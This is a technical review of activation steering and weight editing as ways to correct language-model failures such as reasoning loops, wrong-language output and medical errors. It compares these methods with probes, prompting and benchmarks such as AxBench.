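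OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a Python session with the target model's weights, 50 forward passes (each a batch of test runs), and instructions to improve the model's mathematics without gradient descent. The instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

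Wang and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this edit is equivalent to steering. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) sets out the algebra step by step.

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between their average activations, scaled to length 1, gave a loop direction u. Astra then edited neurons in layers 15 and 19. Write aⱼ for the value of neuron j and wⱼ for its output vector. For 64 neurons in each layer, Astra replaced wⱼ with

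wⱼ − 6(u · wⱼ)u

A neuron that used to write 0.1 along u for each unit of its value now writes −0.5. Adding up the changes for all 64 neurons gives

h′ = h − 6su, where s = the sum of aⱼ(u · wⱼ) over the edited neurons

Here h is what the residual stream would have contained without the edit, and s is how much those neurons would have written along the loop direction. Code that adds −6su while the model runs would have the same effect and leave the weights alone. The push grows with s but keeps the same direction. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured s in layer 15 at 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on finished answers. The edit therefore pushes harder during loops, but it doesn't switch off elsewhere as a strict gate would.

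According to Barry's summary of Astra's logs, the unedited model scored about 9% on practice problems. Removing the loop direction from every neuron in the two layers raised the score to 33%, and reversing it in 64 neurons per layer raised it to 55%. A random direction gave only 12.5%. Finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, while choosing the neurons and the strength took about 8 hours.

Barry replaced the 8-hour search with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the smallest set of numbers that satisfies a list of inequalities. The inequalities require a strong push on tokens inside a loop and almost none on tokens in productive reasoning. The resulting edit used only 8 neurons per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

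The choice of u seems to matter less when the strengths are well chosen. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) took an ordinary difference-in-means direction from Qwen's own answers and edited the 64 neurons that write most along it, but scored only 27.4%. Wang and colleagues had found Qwen's answers to be a worse source than Astra's synthetic texts. Barry also took a direction from the model's own answers, but used the linear programme to set the strengths and reached 47.8%. The two experiments differed in other details, so they don't isolate the cause.

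### A constant vector also stops the loops

A fix for this failure doesn't have to depend on the context. Syed used gradient descent to train a small number of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. Most of the change was in a few internal channels whose values hardly vary from token to token. Changing what these channels write therefore adds nearly the same vector at every token, as an ungated steering vector does.

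Syed checked this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model with these vectors solved 45.8% of 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with edited weights and 11.5% for the unedited model without the vectors.

The constant push makes the model stop early, whether or not it has finished the problem, while Astra's edit lets it reason for longer, with a median of 23,000 tokens per answer. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of Syed's edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. When Astra's model finished its reasoning, 76.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 52.2% for Syed's.

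Combining Astra's edit with a larger version of Syed's at half strength scored 62.2%, well above either edit alone, and used about half as many tokens as Astra's. With both at full strength, the combination scored 49.7%, no better than Astra's edit alone. Unlike Hewitt's vectors, these two edits worked together, but only after Syed tuned the strength.

The constant push may hurt performance outside mathematics. On GSM8K, Syed's edit corrected 605 answers and damaged 44. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it corrected 14 and damaged 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

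### The cheaper fix is to switch thinking off

Takehi and colleagues compared the edited model only with the unedited one. Maier (2026) soon pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming* that they had not compared their edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model chooses its tokens. Yang and colleagues then ran that comparison.

| Setting | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
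|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.6 | 13.7 | 30,900 |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.0) | 17.6 | 33.2 | 29,600 |
| Forced to answer after 8,192 tokens | 33.4 | 53.7 | 10,900 |
| Thinking off | 48.6 | 58.1 | 8,300 |
| Difference-in-means edit | 27.4 | 45.9 | 28,000 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7 | 67.6 | 21,900 |

Leaving thinking off, which is the model's default, recovers 93% of the gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K without changing weights or activations. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats Takehi and colleagues' experiment with Claude in place of Astra. In its first trial, which left thinking off, none of the 256 answers hit the limit. The failure thus depends on the sampling settings and on the user switching thinking on.

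A single answer from the edited model is right more often than one from the model with thinking off, especially on GSM8K. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the edit raised accuracy from 40.7% to 62.4%, and switching thinking off recovered only 56% of that gain. But the edit also uses more tokens. Using those extra tokens to generate several answers with thinking off, then taking the most common one, matched or beat the edit on MATH-500 and GSM8K, though not on MMLU-Pro. Nobody has compared Syed's combined edit with this method, but its 62.2% is well above what a single answer with thinking off achieves.

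A similar edit also failed to beat a simple rule in another task. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) tested the same Qwen model on locating events in videos, where it loops by writing endless timestamps. An edit that removed a repetition direction scored about 4.6 points higher than switching thinking off, but did not differ significantly from the simple rule, which forced the model to stop thinking and answer.

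Astra's search was also unreliable. Takehi and colleagues ran it once for each budget of forward passes, and more passes didn't always improve the results. Maier notes that with 25 passes, Astra's edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. Its IFEval score was 39.9%, below the 49.0% it reached with 10 passes.

### Answers in the wrong language

There is much less evidence that steering can stop a model slipping into the wrong language. *Qwen-Scope* bases this claim on one example, the English answer described earlier. The Qwen team found the Chinese-language feature by ranking features on how active they were in that answer.

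This is a quick way to diagnose one bad output, but the demonstration doesn't measure whether answers remain as accurate. The formula in *Qwen-Scope* subtracts a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, so if steering were left on permanently, it would also push the model away from Chinese when it needs to translate a sentence into Chinese or quote a Chinese name. A useful test would measure both stray text and task accuracy, and include requests that call for both languages.

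The Qwen team sought a lasting fix through training. To reduce switching between languages, they added a penalty on language-specific features during fine-tuning. To reduce repetition, they amplified repetition features to make the model produce loops, then used those loops as bad examples in reinforcement learning. Steering was useful here because loops are otherwise rare in the models' training runs.

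### A gender cue in a classifier

In an older experiment, researchers removed an unwanted cue whose source they knew exactly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a small language model's activations on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession only about 62% of the time.

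The SHIFT method estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's decision. A person then reads the texts on which the most important features are active and marks the features that have nothing to do with the profession. Switching off the marked features raised accuracy to nearly 90% and left the classifier's output almost unrelated to gender. After the researchers retrained the classifier with those features still off, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data.

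SHIFT is attractive because it relies on a person's judgement instead of examples that separate gender from profession. The experiment was an easy test of that judgement, because the researchers had planted the misleading cue themselves and knew what to look for, and gender has clear signs in text, such as pronouns and first names. Someone auditing a real classifier may not recognise a misleading cue when they see it.

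### Why these failures were correctable

In each of these cases, roughly the same change is needed on every input where the model fails. A model that loops should stop repeating itself whatever problem it is given, and a classifier that should ignore gender should ignore it in every biography.

The model must also already be able to solve the problem. When Takehi and colleagues used Astra to edit Gemma 3 270M, a weak model that rarely loops, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Yang and colleagues examined the 426 MATH-500 problems on which unedited Qwen looped in all four attempts. They sampled the unedited model 32 times on each problem, using eight ways to stop or avoid loops. Of the edited model's correct answers, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model had solved at least once in these samples.

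That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on a larger model's solutions, which should have taught it something new, and about 97% of its correct answers were also to listed problems. They therefore counted how many problems outside the list each model could solve when given a similar number of finished attempts. On GSM8K, the trained copy solved 13 more of these than the unedited model with thinking off, so the test could detect new ability there. The model with Astra's edit solved 18 fewer than the unedited model.

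A high initial error rate also makes it easier for an imprecise edit to improve overall accuracy. Unedited Qwen got 92.4% of MATH-500 wrong in Yang and colleagues' test. By the break-even formula from the first section, correcting 8.2% of those wrong answers would offset getting every previously right answer wrong.

The X-ray results only partly fit this pattern. With steering, missed findings became less common on both datasets, but wrong locations became more common. Writing a fuller report is a general habit, whereas locating a finding correctly requires information about the particular image.

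## Why can a model represent an error and still not be corrected?

A probe can often predict from a model's activations that an answer is wrong, but steering the activations away from the pattern that predicts the error may not correct it. Two medical studies tested this in 2026, one on exam questions and the other on messages about patients. In both, most of the errors remained after steering.

### Overthinking in medical exam questions

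Liu tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, with reasoning, at a temperature (0.8) high enough for the answers to differ. If at least six of the ten were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers. The label shows only that the model usually gets the question right, not that it reasoned for too long. These errors look like good targets for steering because the model can already solve the problem, as Qwen could when it looped.

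Liu trained the probe from the first section to tell overthinking errors from other errors, using the activation at the last token of the finished answer. It was 71.6% accurate, against a baseline of 66.7%. It caught only 34% of the overthinking errors and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. With thousands of answers, even a weak signal is easy to tell from chance, so the statistical significance Liu stresses does not show that the signal is strong. A second probe, trained to tell overthinking errors from right answers, reached 81.5%.

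Liu sorted the errors into three modes for steering: overthinking, wrong medical facts, and correct facts joined by faulty logic. Each mode's vector is the average activation over correct answers minus the average over that mode's errors. Mode-specific steering compares the current activation with the three vectors and adds the one that matches. Shared steering adds the direction common to all three for every question. Liu also tried using a probe's weights as the vector, steering several layers at once, taking the vectors from the end of the prompt, and building the vector from up to five directions. In total, Liu tested 29 configurations, most of them on all 1,273 test questions.

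| Intervention on Llama | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-specific vectors | −0.2 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| Shared vector | −12.1 | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Mode-specific vectors from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
| Probe weights, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| Probe weights, strength 3 | −3.8 | 33.7 | 22.4 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
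| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 | 33.1 | 12.2 |

Mode-specific steering corrected about 142 answers and damaged about 144. Some of these changes would have happened without steering, because the model sampled its answers at random. Its unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. None of the 29 configurations produced a gain that Liu could distinguish from chance, and several did clear damage.

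The experiment can't exclude a small gain, since the 95% confidence interval for the mode-specific vectors runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that if the true gain were 2.5 points or more, the chance of 29 results near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. That probability seems far too low. By Liu's estimate, each test had about a 20% chance of detecting such a gain, so 29 independent tests would all miss it about once in 650 times. The tests also weren't independent, since they used the same questions and closely related vectors.

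A more serious problem is that the main test contained few of the errors that steering was meant to correct. Liu labelled the errors at a temperature of 0.8 but tested steering at 0.1, where the model's answers vary much less. In an appendix, Liu reports that the model mostly gets the overthinking questions right at 0.1. Liu also tested steering on 300 questions at 0.8, where there were more errors to correct, and took the majority of three answers to each question. Steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Taking a majority removes many overthinking errors by itself, but steering also lowered the accuracy of single answers, by 7.9 points.

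### The specificity ratio and the erasure test

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering. The specificity ratio measures part of this overlap:

specificity = ‖v − p‖² / ‖v‖²

Here v is the vector for one failure mode, and p is the part of v that lies along the average of all the modes' vectors. The ratio is the fraction of v's squared length that lies outside p. If the average points along (1, 0) and v is (3, 1), then p is (3, 0) and the ratio is 1/10. Liu's value is 0.119, so about 88% of the vector's squared length lies along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general. Steering meant only for overthinking therefore pushes mostly along that shared direction.

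The same calculation gives 0.999 for a refusal vector, and adding that vector did change how often the model refused. Liu suggests that high specificity might predict successful steering, but the comparison can't support this, because Liu computed the shared direction from medical errors alone, and almost any unrelated vector is nearly at right angles to it. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.9998 on average, and there is no reason to expect it to be useful for steering. When Liu included refusal in the shared average, the ratio for refusal fell to 0.851 and the ratio for overthinking rose to 0.335.

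The erasure test removes a direction instead of adding one:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

where d is the difference between the average right answer and the average overthinking error, scaled to length 1. Erasing d at layer 16 caused the 3.6-point loss described in the first section. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing d cost 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points and cost 2.0 at worst.

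Liu concludes that the direction is entangled with the model's reasoning, and adds that the model may need the direction itself to reason correctly. Either explanation would account for the loss. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because erasing a random direction removes, on average, only about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Erasing a direction computed from real activations probably removes much more. Control directions with the same amount of variation would make a fairer comparison. When the erasure was adjusted for how the activations vary, the loss was only 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu calls the method LEACE in the abstract, after an established technique for removing a concept with little other change, but notes in a footnote that full LEACE remains untested.

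Two replications gave similar results. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Liu also used 300 questions from MMLU-STEM, the science, technology and mathematics part of MMLU. A new probe reached 70.0% on these questions, but mode-specific steering produced no net change in accuracy and the shared vector lowered it by 7.0 points. With 300 questions, a gain of a few points would have been hard to detect.

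### What did raise accuracy

A learned edit did better than any fixed vector. Liu trained a small neural network f that computes a correction from the activation h and adds it, giving h′ = h + f(h). Training moved the activations of overthinking errors towards the average activation for right answers, and penalised changes to activations where the answer was already right. The edit raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 right ones wrong. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even though the network halved their activations' distance to the right-answer average.

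Liu calls this preliminary evidence that a nonlinear edit can avoid some of the overlap. The result comes from one run at one layer, with a p-value of 0.025. In a different experiment, the unsteered model scored 68.9% after a small change in how the software prepared its input, so a formatting change alone could produce most of the apparent gain.

Majority voting had a larger effect. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7% but used ten times the compute. Voting removes overthinking errors by definition, because an error is labelled as overthinking only if at least six out of ten answers are right. It corrected only 18.6% of the other errors.

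The activations could also be used to choose between answers and to decide when not to answer. Picking the answer that a correctness probe rated highest out of three gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote of three, though this difference could be due to chance. If the model declined to answer the 40% of questions the probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points. The model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe did (AUROC 0.635 versus 0.610), but asking for it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas using the probe does not change the answer.

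### Missed hazards in medical triage

In the other medical study, the probe was far more accurate. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as an allergic reaction. Doctors had judged that 144 did. The model flagged 65 of these and missed the other 79. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

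The reported gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does is the probe's 98.2% AUROC minus the 45% of hazards the model detected. AUROC and detection rate are different kinds of measure. On plain accuracy, the probe scored about 96% and the model about 70%.

Both figures need caution. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, and the other 200 were real messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier that only recognised which cases doctors had written would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the lowest layer tested, before the model had done much processing, so the wording of the cases may explain much of its success. Testing the probe separately on the written cases and the real messages would help show whether it does.

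Scoring errors may explain part of the model's low score. A program searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 misses probably came from differences in wording.

The SAE experiment is the weakest part of the study. Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 62,662 tokens in their 400 cases. That is very little data for fitting its encoder and decoder, which together have about 117 million weights. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, compared with the 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*. More than a fifth of the features had a statistically significant association with hazards, which suggests that few were specific to hazards.

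Setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in detected cases corrected no misses and damaged no detections. Doubling those values or editing random features also had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the method replaced the whole activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change some of the wording. If no outputs change, even in the control, the edit may not have reached the model's computation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a basic check for this. A steering strength of zero should reproduce the ordinary text exactly, and the effect should grow with the strength.

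A difference-in-means vector did have an effect. It points from the average missed hazard to the average detected one at layer 23.

| Intervention on Qwen | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections damaged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in means, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference in means, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

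Steering with the vector at a strength of 10 added 15 detections. Steering with a nearly identical vector at layer 22, which the paper treats as a separate method, added 11 at a strength of 5. The direction therefore seems to matter, although there was no random control at a strength of 10.

These gains are probably too optimistic. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same hazards they used to compute it, and the best strength was the best of five tried on those cases. Many of the misses were differences in wording, so the vector may also have only led the model to use phrases that the scoring program recognised. The largest omission is the false-alarm rate under steering. If 60 of 1,000 messages contain a hazard, the same proportion as in the real messages, steering would gain about six detections at the reported rates, while a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate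 would add about nine false alarms. That might be a fair trade in medicine, but nobody can judge it without knowing that rate.

Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. On the cases doctors wrote, editing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses and damaged 25 of 47 detections. Editing random concepts corrected 26 misses and damaged 29 detections. The labelled concepts had nearly the same average activation in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051).

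### Why detecting and correcting come apart

One explanation is that a probe can find information the model makes little use of. A probe is trained to separate two sets of examples, whether or not later layers respond to the direction it finds. Suppose two entries of an activation average (0, 0) on wrong answers and (2, 0) on right ones, and the same random noise is added to both entries. The best probe has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. Steering along this direction also changes the second entry, even though its average is the same for right and wrong answers, while steering along the difference in means, (2, 0), changes only the first.

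*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds this kind of mismatch in real models. In all six of its main comparisons, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it, and the better steering directions lay closer to the difference in means. The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies emotions in models that handle text, images and sound, steering at the best steering layer had about 26 times the effect of steering at the best detection layer on one model.

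*Say What You Know* (2026) measures the angle between a probe's direction and the direction that determines the model's answer in multimodal models. The angle was between 86° and 89° on every task, so steering along one direction barely changes the activation along the other. This explains why the probe's direction is a poor choice for steering, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, and activations along nearly perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

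A probe for errors may also detect something about the question instead of the model's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor et al., 2026) tests for this by training correctness probes on other models' activations on the same question. If these predict the errors equally well, the original probe could be detecting how difficult the question is. Neither medical study made this comparison. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) found that truthfulness probes carry over only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against one general "truth" direction that a developer could steer along.

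Choosing a better steering direction would not solve every case. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' beliefs in games with the moves they make. The models earned less than they could have by acting on their beliefs. This was true even of beliefs they had stated, so the gap doesn't depend on measuring beliefs with a probe. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a vector linked to an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random vector. Replacing the model's whole state over 12 tokens with the state from another run produced the action in 20.8% of cases, which suggests that a single direction was too little, though the full replacement also usually failed.

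Another explanation is that the error becomes clearly detectable too late to correct, and Liu's study provides fairly good evidence for this. At the end of the question, before the model began writing, a probe detected overthinking with a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Liu compares this with 71.6% at the end of the answer, but the equivalent figure there is 62.3%. The signal still grows as the model writes, and it is strongest once the answer is finished.

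Liu tried to deal with this by steering only at tokens where a probe predicted failure. The probe was trained on finished answers, and at its ordinary threshold it predicted failure at 93% of tokens during generation, so it hardly worked as a gate. The best gated version gained 2.7 points on 300 questions, which could be due to chance.

Early steering is also difficult because the model may not have computed the right answer yet. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from runs in which a model writes out its reasoning and inserts them into runs in which it answers at once. This recovered the answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of these activations therefore contain what a correction needs, but the model has to write out its reasoning first to produce them.

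Liu's overlap explanation is compatible with all of this, but the cases in the previous section suggest a simpler one. A fixed vector may work best when every failure needs the same change. The correct option differs from one exam question to the next, whereas every missed hazard in triage requires the model to raise the alarm, and a fixed vector did produce a net gain in triage.

Poor methods could still account for some of the failures. Liu's check that the steering code worked was weak, since refusals rose only from 4 to 9 of 50 prompts. A second check, on truthfulness, showed no significant gain. Liu also tested no vector trained on the model's outputs, so the 29 configurations provide little evidence about optimised steering vectors. ChainSearch included one, and it gained only two problems out of 256.

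Other experiments had results similar to Liu's. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that probes could predict correctness in six code-writing diffusion models (which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token), but steering gave no reliable gain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a separate study by Yuan and colleagues in which steering along a correctness probe did not consistently help two other models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing the intervention. One was an adapter trained by reinforcement learning on the reward for whole answers, which is close to the fairer test that ChainSearch lacked. None of the seven raised success on held-out questions, though the tests were small. Together, these results make it unlikely that Liu's result came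 merely from an unlucky choice of vector, but trained interventions might still work, since nobody has tested them at scale.

### Predicting where steering will work

If a good probe doesn't guarantee good steering, researchers need another way to predict which vectors are worth trying. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the logit lens, described earlier for SAE features, to the activations at each layer. For prompts with a one-token answer, it measures how often the top prediction is the correct token. Computing this share, called the linear accuracy, requires no training.

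Billa tested whether the highest linear accuracy at any layer predicts how much a difference-in-means vector can raise the probability of a target token. The main test used 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with balanced examples and matching prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the Europe/Asia pair had a linear accuracy of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. For "ancient" and "modern", both numbers were zero. Across five models, the rank correlation between linear accuracy and steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

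The method works because a vector added near the end of the network has a fairly direct effect on the output. If multiplying the vector by the output matrix gives the target token a high score, adding the vector makes that token more likely. For "even" and "odd", the linear accuracy was a moderate 0.27, but the target token ranked below 13,000th by the vector's scores, and steering did almost nothing.

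A trained probe was a much worse guide to where to steer than the logit lens. The probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but on prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at its best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer selected using the logit lens. The layer selected this way matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of five prompt families. For geography, it was the final layer, where steering had almost no effect. Excluding the final layer from the selection fixed this.

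The correlations are high partly because a concept with a linear accuracy of zero nearly always has a steering effect of zero. Among pairs with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. On families of prompts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. Real failure modes are probably more like those mixed families than the matched pairs.

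Billa's steering also doesn't make answers right, which is a larger problem for error correction. In one demonstration, a vector made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". The method predicts whether a vector can promote a chosen token, true or false, but a developer correcting errors doesn't know which token to promote. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, the logit lens ranked the right token first in at most 17% of cases, compared with 47% to 95% on prompts it answered correctly. By Billa's measure, fixed vectors are therefore least likely to work on the prompts that need correction.

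Liu adapted the measure to overthinking. The overthinking direction separated the two classes with only 58.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the trained probe. Its top tokens at layer 16 included "Knight" and "iagnostics", which have no obvious connection to reasoning mistakes. These results are consistent with the failure to steer, but Liu applied the measure after that failure and to only one kind of error.

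*Look Before You Steer* tests whether the overlap between SAE features, discussed earlier, can predict how strong a push each feature needs to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The strongest rank correlation between overlap and push was −0.55. The method could sort easy features from hard ones, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82, but could not predict the strength needed. Braun hopes that researchers will eventually predict steerability from a description of the behaviour alone, which would require knowing which behaviours models represent linearly.

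*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that compares steered and unsteered activations over the first few generated tokens. It then forecasts whether the full response will miss the intended concept, include it or become incoherent. The predictor was trained on part of a collection of 1.4 million responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. Its macro-F1, a score averaged over the three outcomes where 1 is perfect, was about 0.8 for concepts seen in training and 0.7 for new ones. This is accurate enough to save time when searching for a steering strength, because a developer can abandon a bad setting after six tokens.

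For error correction, a predictor would have to forecast damage as well as success. *Look Before You Steer* leaves side effects to later work, and Fan and colleagues count a response as successful if it is coherent and includes the concept, even if it is wrong. Billa measured how much each vector disturbed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Higher linear accuracy tended to go with a larger steering effect per unit of disturbance (a correlation of about 0.64). This relationship has not been tested on vectors meant to correct wrong answers.

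## How do the two approaches compare on the same tests, and what do they damage?

Most experiments described so far compared one kind of steering with no steering. To find out whether targeted features or global vectors work better, researchers have to test both on the same model, with the same goal and scoring. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, made this comparison for 500 concepts. SAE features scored far below prompting, fine-tuning and the best trained vector.

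### AxBench and its ranking

AxBench takes its concepts from the automatic labels of public SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and has two tasks. In the detection task, each method scores how strongly a passage contains the concept. Some passages are deliberately difficult because they use a word linked to the concept, but in a different sense.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to include the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean described earlier, so an answer rated 2 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5, and one that ignores the instruction scores 0. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction telling the model to include the concept in its answers.

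The table gives averages over two layers of each model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT trains edits to its activations within a small subspace.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
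| SAE feature, chosen on training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

A method's detection score poorly predicts how well it steers. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training passages greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, which would be expected if the features that detect a concept differ from those that produce it. Difference-in-means vectors beat the labelled SAE features on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

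The supervised steering vector, at the bottom of the table, averaged 0.026. When Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained vectors with the same likelihood loss, more tuning and the same scoring, the average was about 0.65. A low score on AxBench can therefore reflect how researchers trained or scaled a vector rather than a limit of the method. Similarly, Wu, Arora and colleagues point out that SAE features scored poorly partly because their automatic labels favour individual words over abstract ideas.

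### Better features and better labels

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features whose output score showed that they could affect what the model writes.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the new set-up, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
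| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and nearly matched it at layer 20. But three quarters of the layer 31 improvement over the original result appeared before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also makes the test easier. Each AxBench concept comes from one SAE feature, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts that the SAE can steer towards, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500.

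*Steering LLMs?* replaces the automatic labels with tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature is active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few in other posts, the method labels it "baseball". It excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts, drops features with very low output scores and keeps the 50 best matches from each site. It also sets a separate steering strength for each feature.

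On several of the sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original experiments. Prompting stayed ahead and also improved, probably because the model understood the simpler labels better. The features came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must be in relevance and fluency. This means SAE steering could bring up the topic but harmed the answer more than prompting did. The paper describes feature steering as "controlled damage" and as less useful in production than in research.

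### Where prompting stands now

Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench, and one of the best works by imitating it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt, and measured how much the prompt changed the activations at each token. They found that prompts change some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same change at every token.

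Their method, A-PSR, therefore learns a strength for each token. In every layer it computes

h′ = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

where z is the steering vector, and w and b set the strength from the current activation. Training adjusts all three until the steered activations match those produced by the prompt.

On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. The prompting baseline seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained 1.079 on the larger model with its own prompts. A-PSR scored higher because its answers included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

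Prompting and steering can work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether models followed formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections. Gemma-2-2B complied 66.8% of the time when the instruction was in the prompt. Adding a single-layer version of their steering method raised this to 83.2%, but coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5 out of 100.

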